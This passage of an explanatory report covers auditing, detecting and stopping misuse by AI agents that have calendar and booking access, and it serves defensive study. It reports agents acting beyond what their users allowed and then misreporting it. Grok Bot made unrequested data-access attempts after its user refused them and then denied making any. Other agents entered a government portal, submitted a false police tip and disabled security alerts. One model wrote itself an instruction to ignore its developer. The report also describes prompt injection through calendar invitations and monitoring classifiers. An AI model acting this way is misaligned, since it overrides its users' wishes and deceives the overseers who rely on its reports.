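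One `act` entry can contain another. If Dana's scheduler passes a dinner reservation to a restaurant agent, the token can name the restaurant agent as the current actor, with the scheduler nested inside it. Under the standard, a server deciding whether to allow a request considers only the current actor, not earlier ones, which are included for information. An investigator would want the whole chain, because the mistake may have started with the scheduler.

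The two names don't prove that Dana wanted the action, because an agent steered by an outsider would present the same token. The calendar provider also has to support such tokens and copy the actor into its log. If it records only `sub`, the entry will again look like Dana's own action.

Dana's consent doesn't identify the agent either, because an ordinary permission screen names only the application. In 2025, engineers submitted a draft to the IETF that would let the application name the agent when it asks for consent. The user would then approve that specific agent, and the resulting token would identify it. The draft was an individual proposal, not an adopted standard.

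#### Work by identity providers and NIST

Companies that manage employees' logins are building these functions into their products. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* describes a gateway, a separate service that receives an agent's requests and can record, hold or refuse them. For applications that already work with Okta, the gateway supports access through a protocol called Cross-App Access. For outside services such as Slack, Okta handles the OAuth consent. Okta says neither the agent nor the service it calls needs any new code, which would make the gateway quicker to adopt than a new kind of token. The gateway would cover only the agents that a company has configured to use it.

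NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 on identity and authorisation for AI agents. It invited comments on a proposed project to show how existing standards could be used to identify agents, control their access and link their actions to the people responsible. As a concept paper, it does not require calendar providers to record anything new.

Websites can fill in part of the agent field from requests signed with Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, has accepted these signatures since June 2025. In July 2026 it gave some business customers a searchable directory of the bots and agents it tracks. A booking site could then log which company's agent made a reservation, if the agent signs its requests.

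### Grok Bot's background check-ins

In November 2026 a security company found that an agent called Grok Bot had been trying to read its employees' calendars and mail without being asked. Grok Bot runs on a platform made by Cursor, a maker of programming tools. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes the aim as an agent that persists between sessions and does "work that starts without a prompt". According to eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer*, each bot has a cloud computer and can keep working when its user is away from their own computer.

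The finding comes from NewCore's *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026). NewCore sells a gateway for AI agents and routes its own employees' agents through it. The gateway can hold an agent's call, notify the owner by phone and reject the call if the owner doesn't approve it within three minutes.

An employee asked Grok Bot for the day's schedule. A few hours after that conversation ended, the bot tried to read the calendar again, according to Playtech.ro's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, which cites the trade publication Dark Reading. A notification from the gateway alerted the owner, and NewCore's researchers began to investigate.

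They set up a second bot on another employee's account. socialmag.news' *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié* gives the details. The employee had the bot review some proposed code changes, find related items in the company's tracking tools and post a summary on Slack, and approved each access from his phone. During the afternoon the bot offered four times to do something regularly:

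- prepare a morning briefing
- count code changes every evening
- repeat other analyses
- accept meeting invitations

The user refused each time the bot offered recurring check-ins. The bot replied, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins," as quoted in Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. The conversation ended at 16:14. At 7:46 the next morning, the user's phone showed a request to read his calendar. The bot then tried every application it had ever been connected to, in two bursts.

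Over five days, the two bots made 31 unrequested attempts to access calendars, mail, Slack, GitHub and the note-taking service Notion. The gateway held every attempt for approval, nobody approved any of them, and none reached the data. According to Playtech.ro, all 31 were attempts to read, although the connections would also have allowed the bots to change events and send mail.

Some attempts happened while an owner's laptop was closed and asleep. Cybernews describes the laptops as powered off, but either way the requests started on the provider's servers.

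When the researchers asked the bot about these calls, it said it had made none. The chat history showed none either, and Grok Bot had not notified its owner. The only alerts came from NewCore's gateway. According to socialmag.news, NewCore thinks the background runs were probably missing from the history the model could consult. If so, the bot answered from an incomplete record, as Instinct may have done about its login, and need not have intended to deceive.

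NewCore contacted xAI's support team on November 4. The next day, support confirmed that the check-ins were a built-in feature and that neither users nor administrators could turn them off. On November 12, xAI added a setting called "Proactive messages" that lets team administrators turn them off. The check-ins remain on by default.

#### How well the case is confirmed

NewCore has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the gateway that caught the requests. Its detailed evidence covers two accounts, and according to socialmag.news, nobody has publicly and independently verified the logs. NewCore says it later saw the same check-ins on several more accounts. NewCore also made the support team's reply public.

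According to socialmag.news, the vendor's documentation for Grok Bot describes a bot that looks for work to propose and warns that turning off notifications doesn't stop the checks. The official list of updates for November 16 mentions the new setting. These sources are good evidence that the background checks exist, but the number and timing of the attempts depend on NewCore's log.

One scheduled run can try several applications, and an agent whose requests keep expiring may try more often than one that gets an answer, so the figure of 31 is not a reliable count of separate decisions to disobey. The case also doesn't show what the bot would have done with the data, because it never received any.

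xAI could fairly object that the owner had refused the bot's offers of regular tasks, and that the background checks were a separate feature. But he had no switch for that feature and no sign in the conversation that it existed. He had told the bot he wanted no recurring check-ins, and it had agreed. By Saltzer and Schroeder's test, which starts from the wishes of the person who controls the information, the next morning's attempts went against them. The case is weaker for the first bot, whose owner is not reported to have refused anything.

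#### A record the agent doesn't write

The people affected could have looked for these calls in the chat history, Grok Bot's notifications or the bot's answer to a direct question. All three came from the system under investigation and would have led them to conclude that nothing had happened. An agent's own account therefore can't serve as the record of what it did, but it can help explain an entry that another system has recorded.

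A vendor's promise of logging needs checking. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a page that tracks changes to Cursor's documentation, lists a new page from September 3 on Grok Bot's security that covers logging, among other subjects. But NewCore reports that the platform gave owners no record of individual background runs. It advises companies to ask each vendor which runs its servers can start on their own and where customers can see those runs.

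Google's logs would not have recorded these 31 attempts, because the gateway stopped them before they reached Google. Without a gateway, the reads would have gone through, but Google's calendar log would still not have shown them because it doesn't record event reads. The OAuth log might have shown calls from Grok Bot, but recognising them as unauthorised would have required knowing that no employee had asked for them.

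A gateway can also miss some of an agent's actions. eWeek reports that Grok Bot can sign in to websites that offer no connector. The bot's actions in a browser on its cloud computer may never pass through a gateway for connector calls. NewCore's log is complete evidence only for the calls that passed through its gateway.

### Keeping the log intact

An agent with broad access to a company's systems may also be able to reach the company's logs. METR found no case in which an agent had effectively erased this evidence, but an intruder using an agent's token would have an obvious reason to try. The first protection is to send log entries to a separate account as they are written, and to give the agent no permission to change or delete them there.

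A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different code. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the function that calculates the hash. If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 100, its hash and the 60 that follow no longer match.

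An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate all 61 hashes to produce a consistent forgery. They could also delete the last ten entries, which would leave a shorter chain with no visible break. To detect either change, the company can copy the latest hash and the number of entries to a system the intruder can't reach. If it does this every hour, the intruder can change only the entries added since the last copy without causing a mismatch.

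A hash chain can't detect a false statement that an agent wrote to the log, or an action that nobody recorded. Comparing two independent logs is a better test of completeness. If the gateway let 42 calendar requests through on Monday and Microsoft's activity log shows 45 from the same application, three requests bypassed the gateway.

Microsoft also lets administrators disable auditing or exempt a particular account from mailbox auditing. They often have legitimate reasons to do this, such as a backup program that produces millions of entries. An agent with administrator access might be able to do the same, so any change to these settings should be logged in the separate account.

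### What the log reveals about people

A log detailed enough to explain every action can become a second copy of the calendar. If it stores the title of each event that Dana's agent reads, IT staff can search the log and find "Oncology follow-up", even if Dana has hidden the event from all her colleagues. If she deletes the event, its title stays in the log for another six months or a year. The log also includes guests such as Owen, who may not know that an agent is involved.

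The text of the request can reveal even more. If the log includes "Move my Thursday meeting, I have a job interview", Dana's employer can see the reason for a change that would otherwise look routine. Log entries also show when people start work and how long they take to answer their phones, and a manager might use this information to judge staff who never agreed to that use.

Recording reads makes an audit log much larger. If an agent checks four applications every fifteen minutes, it makes 384 reads a day for one employee and 192,000 for a company of 500. Almost all of these reads will be of no interest, but together they show what each person had in their calendar and inbox throughout the day.

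The simplest way to reduce this is to store identifiers where the content isn't needed. Event 5203 is enough to show which meeting the agent changed, and someone with access to the calendar can look up the rest. NIST's catalogue similarly includes an optional control that limits personal information in audit records. Hashing a title protects it less than it seems to, because anyone can hash "Oncology follow-up" and search for a match.

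If an agent permanently deletes event 5203 and the log records only its identifier, nobody can tell what was lost or restore it. A company could keep the old contents of changed or deleted events, along with the wording of each request, in a restricted store for 30 days, and keep the remaining log fields for a year. People usually notice a deleted appointment within a month. If someone discovered a slow theft of calendar data after eight months, the company would still have the times, tokens and applications, but not the wording of the requests.

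Anyone who opens the restricted store should have to give a reason, and the log should record that they opened it. Dana could also see the entries about her own agent, which would help her notice a cancellation she never asked for. Some of those entries would include details about Owen, so her view would have to leave out whatever his calendar hides from her.

Every additional log also gives another company a copy of the logged data. NewCore warns that whatever Grok Bot reads can remain in transcripts and logs held by the AI vendors behind it. A gateway raises the same concern because it receives calls to the calendar, inbox and chat service, and may hold the credentials for all three. A company that buys a gateway to monitor its agents should ask how long the operator keeps the contents of each call and which of the operator's staff can read them.

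## Noticing misuse and shutting it off

A company whose agents make 192,000 reads a day needs software to pick out the few log entries that deserve a person's attention. An alert from that software is only a reason to look. To get from an alert to a finding, such as "an outsider used Dana's agent to copy her meetings", an investigator would usually:

1. Gather every entry for the same request or token from the calendar's log, the agent's records and any gateway.
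2. Put the entries in order of time, to see what the agent read before it acted.
3. Ask the user what they had requested, preferably by phone, because an agent connected to the inbox might read the question or answer it.
4. Test the innocent explanations, and write down any that the evidence can't rule out.

### Signals and their innocent explanations

Six signals are worth watching for in calendar and booking logs. Each has an ordinary explanation.

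| Signal | Possible misuse | Innocent explanation | What helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant to an unknown application | Someone tricked an employee into approving it | The employee is trying a new scheduling tool | The application's publisher and scopes, and the employee's answer |
| Calls when no task is running | A thief is using the token, or the agent has started work by itself | The user scheduled a morning summary | A schedule that the user created |
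| A burst of reads across applications | Someone is collecting everything the agent can reach | The user asked for help preparing for a meeting, or the agent is indexing a new account | The wording of the request and the date of the grant |
| An event containing details of other meetings | Hidden instructions made the agent copy them | The user wanted a weekly plan in the calendar | Who can see the event, and what the agent read just before |
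| A new outside guest | The guest is there to receive private data | The guest is a new client or a job applicant | Whether the user named the guest |
| A login just after the agent read a code from the inbox | The agent has entered an account that nobody connected to it | The user asked for a task on that website | The request, and whether the user had allowed such logins |

These signals are usually innocent, since people often try new tools and meet new clients. They are more informative in sequence. In Miggo's attack, Gemini read an outsider's invitation and then created an event. Both steps are routine, but there is no good reason to create an event when the user has only asked whether they are free.

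An alert can also correctly flag access but attribute it to the wrong source. Grok Bot's unrequested check-ins looked much like a thief testing stolen tokens, but they came from a feature its maker had built in.

Some misuse produces none of the six signals. When Dana's agent cancelled her supplier call, it used an approved application, acted during a task she had started, and invited nobody new. To catch this, the company would need to compare the agent's action with her request, for example by looking for cancellations when the request mentions only a booking.

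### A login request from Iran

Security teams have long treated a login from an unexpected country as a sign of a stolen account, but agents make this sign less reliable. In one reported case, an Instinct user's phone carrier sent them a login request that appeared to come from Iran. The user's own assistant had apparently made the attempt, though only the carrier's records could confirm that.

A permitted agent can easily appear to be in a foreign country because it may run on a cloud computer far from its user. Websites also normally guess a visitor's country by looking up their network address in a database, and the guess can be wrong if the address has changed hands or the traffic passes through a relay. The apparent location is therefore weak evidence of where the agent was, and weaker evidence of who was using it.

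The user still has to decide whether to approve the request, and refusing is safer when they aren't sure. Refusing may only interrupt an errand, but approving could give a thief control of the phone account. The thief might then move the number to another phone and receive every login code sent by text message.

Before signing in to the carrier, an agent could tell its user to expect a request to approve the login. A thief's login would arrive without this warning. If the agent never warns its user, the user may get used to approving logins from odd places, which would make a thief's attempt more likely to succeed.

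### Fixed rules, baselines and decoys

A fixed rule describes a suspicious pattern in advance. For example, it might raise an alert when an agent creates an event that has an outside guest and repeats the titles of two other meetings. An analyst can easily see why the rule raised the alert, and can adjust the rule if it flags too many harmless weekly plans. The rule fails if the agent rewords the titles, as language models do when summarising.

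Anthropic has tested similar protections on its own agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, or for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company later built further measures against the unwanted behaviour it disclosed in October 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that these measures blocked every disclosed case in a test. Blocking those cases is a minimum requirement, because Anthropic already knew about them. The test doesn't show how many new cases the measures would catch or how much legitimate work they would interrupt.

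A baseline is a record of an agent's normal behaviour. Software compares the agent's later activity with it. Suppose Dana's agent reads an average of 40 events a day, with a standard deviation of 12. If it reads 100 in one day, that is five standard deviations above average, and the software raises an alert. The cause may be a thief downloading her calendar, or Dana planning next year's holidays. This check would not detect Miggo's attack, which needed only to read one day's events and create one new entry.

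Researchers have measured baselines for how people search their own computers. Ben Salem and Stolfo (2011), in *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection*, reasoned that an intruder who doesn't know where things are will search more widely than the owner. Their software detected all the intruders in their experiment, with a false positive rate of 1.1%. The difference may be smaller with agents, since an ordinary request to prepare for the day can lead an agent to search the whole inbox.

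A baseline also goes out of date when the agent's developer replaces the model. OpenAI monitored the summaries that its models write for themselves during long tasks, looking for instructions to hide mistakes or other misconduct. It detected them in 2.15% of the monitored summaries while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. This eightfold difference suggests that the models' successors could differ as much in how they use a calendar. A new agent has no history, so if it checks the calendar every fifteen minutes from its first day, the software will treat that as normal.

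A decoy is a record with no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. Decoys suit files and passwords better than calendar events, because a calendar agent reads everything in the period its user asks about. A fake "Merger talks" entry on Thursday would raise a false alert whenever the user asked about Thursday, and the agent might refuse to book that hour.

There are better places for one:

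- On a separate calendar that nobody uses, a decoy would catch an intruder who opens everything the token can reach. It would also catch an agent that indexes every calendar when Dana first connects it.
- In an event from several years ago, a decoy would catch a full download but not someone interested in next week.
- A unique phrase in the notes of a real event would let a filter recognise a copy of those notes in a new event or an outgoing email, unless the agent had reworded them.
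- A false password in the notes would raise an alert only if somebody tried to log in with it.

The first two decoys work only if the system logs reads, and Google's calendar log doesn't record them. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how well any of these decoys detects agents in calendars.

### Four bad calls among 400,000

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a company's 2,000 agents make 400,000 calendar calls a day, and four of the calls are unauthorised. The company's detector catches 99% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector:

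- True alarms: 4 × 0.99 ≈ 4
- False alarms: 399,996 × 0.001 ≈ 400

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If each takes an analyst ten minutes, the day's alarms take about 67 hours, a full day's work for more than eight people. The analysts would soon expect false alarms and might dismiss the real ones just as quickly.

The company could instead judge each agent's whole day at once. Suppose the four bad calls came from two agents, so that two of the 2,000 agent-days are bad. With the same two rates, the result is much better:

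- True alarms: 2 × 0.99 ≈ 2
- False alarms: 1,998 × 0.001 ≈ 2

About half the alarms are now real, and checking all four takes 40 minutes. But the rates need not stay the same when the unit changes. Each agent makes 200 calls a day. If the company kept the old detector and flagged any agent with at least one suspicious call, the chance of flagging a legitimate agent-day would be

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

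If false alarms occur independently, about 360 agents would be wrongly flagged every day, which is little better than 400 wrongly flagged calls. To reduce that to two, the company needs a detector that is far better at recognising a day of legitimate activity. That may be achievable, because a day's records show the requests, the reads and the changes together. The detector could also catch a smaller share of misuse, since two bad calls are easy to overlook among 198 ordinary ones.

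Judging a whole day's activity at once also delays the alarm. If a thief downloads the calendar at nine in the morning, the software doesn't check the activity until midnight. The company could instead judge each request as soon as the agent finishes it, which gives the detector some context without the long wait.

Requiring a second signal can also reduce false alarms. Suppose half the unauthorised calls involve a new outside guest, but only 0.5% of the false alarms do. If the analysts looked only at flagged calls with such a guest, they would see about two real cases and two false alarms a day. They would miss the other two real cases, so the company might reserve this test for alarms that need an immediate response.

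Anthropic was looking for much rarer events when it searched for models that had reached the open internet during tests. Its two-stage scan of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, or about one in 120 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If the first stage had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts, the second would have had 481,000 to examine. Nobody knows how many incidents the scan missed.

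### How long detection has taken

Companies that develop AI agents have taken weeks or months to notice unauthorised actions by their own agents. Two of the best-documented cases happened in 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither involved a calendar, and both agents were running in internal tests or training.

On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unwanted behaviour, and Anthropic judges that the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

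According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, stopped the automated test that had produced it, and notified the police on October 7. The dates come from the police, who were relaying what Anthropic had told them. The police had already flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the unit that vets tips, but the department still called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

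In the second case, an OpenAI model researching public statistics entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed government websites in June without authorisation, and apologises. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline, drawn from emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November. The agent got in on June 18, US time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, and the company emailed the government agency responsible on September 10.

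Mediafax reports two less serious incidents at OpenAI. In one, an internal model tried access keys that other people had accidentally left in public code. In the other, a model added instructions to its own working summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages.

| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
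| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | By August 12 | Up to 55 days |
| Instructions in a model's own summaries (OpenAI) | July 18 | August 9 | 22 days |
| Exposed access keys (OpenAI) | May 15 | May 25 | 10 days |

These cases don't show how long detection usually takes, because the companies chose which incidents to publish and nobody can report the ones they haven't found.

The two longest delays ended because of an unrelated event. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed its past training and test runs and found the Medicare access. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic began its own review that month, after OpenAI's disclosure. Without the Hugging Face attack, both incidents might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

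The affected organisations did little better. The police filter detected an unwanted message but not its origin, and the Australian government learned of the breach from OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A booking company probably can't count on noticing a stranger's agent before the agent's developer does, or on the developer reporting it promptly.

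Stopping misuse can take much less time than noticing it. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using its models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

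### Stopping the agent

The first step is to suspend the agent, and someone other than the agent should be able to do this in one action. A message telling it to stop may not work, as Summer Yue found with her inbox. Closing the laptop may not work either if the agent runs on its provider's servers. The company has to suspend the agent there or in the staff directory, along with its scheduled tasks and any other agents it has started. The company should not delete the agent's account yet, because this may also erase its history.

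The agent must not be able to change the alerts meant to catch it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it took its user's instruction not to send Slack messages to cover monitoring notifications too. Nobody had attacked the agent, and read-only access to those settings would have prevented the mistake.

Automatic suspension works in seconds, but every false alarm causes an interruption. With the per-call detector from the example, the company would wrongly suspend about 360 agents a day. It could instead hold a single suspicious call for approval and automatically suspend the agent only for something much harder to explain innocently, such as a login with a decoy password.

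### Cutting off the access

Suspending an agent stops it from acting but doesn't stop a thief who has copied its token, so the company also has to revoke the agent's tokens. Revoking a refresh token stops the thief from obtaining new access tokens, but an access token the thief already has may keep working until it expires.

A calendar server may keep accepting an agent's access token after a user has revoked the agent's access. Many access tokens carry their own expiry time and the provider's digital signature, and the server checks both without contacting the service that issued the token. This saves a step on every request, but it means the server doesn't learn about the revocation. If the user revokes access at 9:10, the server may still accept a one-hour token issued at 9:00 until 10:00. RFC 7009, the IETF's standard for revoking OAuth tokens, allows for this design by requiring providers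 to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommending it for access tokens.

The calendar server could check every token with the issuer, but this would require an extra exchange each time. Microsoft has a compromise called continuous access evaluation, in which the issuer notifies participating services of important events, such as an administrator disabling an account. According to Microsoft's documentation as of 2025, this usually worked almost at once but could take up to 15 minutes. Both the application and the service have to support it.

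Changing the password may not end an application's access to a calendar. As of 2025, Google's developer documentation listed a password change as a reason a refresh token would stop working only if the token included access to Gmail. A token for the calendar alone could keep working, so Dana should also remove the application from the list of connected apps in her account settings.

Revoking every token can still leave other ways in:

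| What remains | Why revoking the token doesn't remove it | What does |
|---|---|---|
| A logged-in browser on the agent's cloud computer | The session doesn't depend on the token | Signing out of all sessions |
| A login at the dentist's website, made with an emailed code | The dentist's server doesn't know that Dana disconnected her inbox | Signing out on that website |
| Sharing with an outsider's account | The calendar stores this setting separately | Removing the outsider |
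| A private web link to the calendar | Anyone with the link can open it | Resetting the link |
| Passwords found in events or emails | They belong to other services | Changing them there |

Disconnecting an account also does not delete data the agent's company has already copied. Libero Quotidiano, an Italian newspaper, reports that the Instinct user who disconnected Google received a summary of their emails a few hours later. The assistant said it had stored the messages as readable text so that it could search them. The company's terms allow Instinct to keep using data it has already indexed after a user disconnects the service. The newspaper adds that the company may also train its models on the data unless the user follows its deletion procedure.

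Someone who disconnects an agent after an incident should also send a deletion request and ask whether it covers indexes, backups and training data. The request won't remove copies of the calendar that a thief has downloaded.

### Preserving the evidence

The company should copy its logs before it repairs the calendar, because repairs add new entries and can overwrite old contents. It needs copies of the calendar's log, the record of grants, the gateway's log and the agent's session, including the text the model had read. The agent's vendor may hold the session and delete it on a schedule, so on the first day the company should ask the vendor to keep it.

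Investigators also need a copy of any invitation that may have contained hidden instructions. They should save it as a file that no agent can read, then remove the original from every calendar that received it so that the next agent to look at that week doesn't read the same instructions. They should check the agent's long-term memory too, because the instructions may have caused the agent to store something there.

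Suspending the agent and revoking its access shouldn't wait until the evidence has been copied. If the system sends its logs to a separate account as it writes them, most of that evidence is already safe.

### Restoring events and bookings

Restoring a backup of the whole calendar is quick but can do further damage. Suppose Dana's agent has changed 60 events since Monday, and three of the changes were unauthorised. Restoring Sunday's backup would reverse all 60, including the 57 she wanted. With a good log, the company can list every change made with the agent's token and ask her which ones to undo.

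Whoever repairs the calendar also has to account for what has happened since. If Dana has arranged something else for the hour of her cancelled supplier call, putting the call back creates a conflict. Restoring a meeting may send its guests new invitations, and they will need an explanation if they have already received a cancellation. Dana can't restore her cancelled clinic slot or her lost place on the gym's waiting list herself, because the booking systems control both.

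Slow detection can make it impossible to restore a deleted event from the calendar's trash. Google Calendar keeps deleted events there for about 30 days. A company that took 72 days to notice a deletion, as long as Anthropic took to notice the police tip, would need its own copy of the event or a guest who still had the invitation.

Some effects are permanent. Owen's colleagues will still know about his hospital appointment, and a patient who missed a scan because an agent deleted the reminder may wait months for a new appointment. The user may also have to pay for a non-refundable booking. According to Libero Quotidiano, Instinct's terms make the assistant the user's agent and allow it to enter into transactions that bind the user.

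### Telling the people affected

If an outsider copied a week of events from Dana's calendar, the company should tell Dana, Owen, the supplier and anyone else whose details appeared in those events. Each of them needs to know what the outsider may have seen and when, and whether to distrust a meeting link or a change of location. The company should not send this warning through an account that the intruder may still control.

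OpenAI notified Australia by emailing an address that members of the public use to report security flaws. Information Age reports that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's payments, first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. A phone call to the agency's security team would probably have saved several of those days.

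The notice was also too reassuring. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). By late September the company had changed its account. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces a statement that the model had retrieved internal files and credentials, though no individual patient records. An agency that relied on the first version might have left those credentials in use. A company often has to send a notice before it has finished investigating, so it should state which questions are still open and when it will write again.

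The law sets deadlines for some of these notices. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes accidental loss or alteration of personal data as well as unauthorised access to it, so an agent's mistake can count as a breach. Article 33 requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring organisations to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches, so organisations should check the version now in force.

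Australia's Privacy Act gives an organisation that suspects a serious breach 30 days to assess it. If the breach is likely to cause serious harm, the organisation must notify the regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable. US health privacy rules give clinics and other covered organisations at most 60 days after discovery to tell patients. A breach counts as discovered on the day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence, so the 60 days may start before a clinic that never reads its logs learns of the breach.

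These laws protect personal data, but an agent can enter a system without accessing any. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, after Anthropic's report of October 9, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify the parties affected by security incidents involving their models.

Dana's duties depend on which calendar she connected. If it belongs to her employer, the employer has to decide whether the GDPR or a similar law requires a notice. If it is her own, she probably has no duty under the GDPR to tell Owen, because the GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities. The companies that run the calendar and the agent may still have duties, but they may not know who Owen is or how to reach him.
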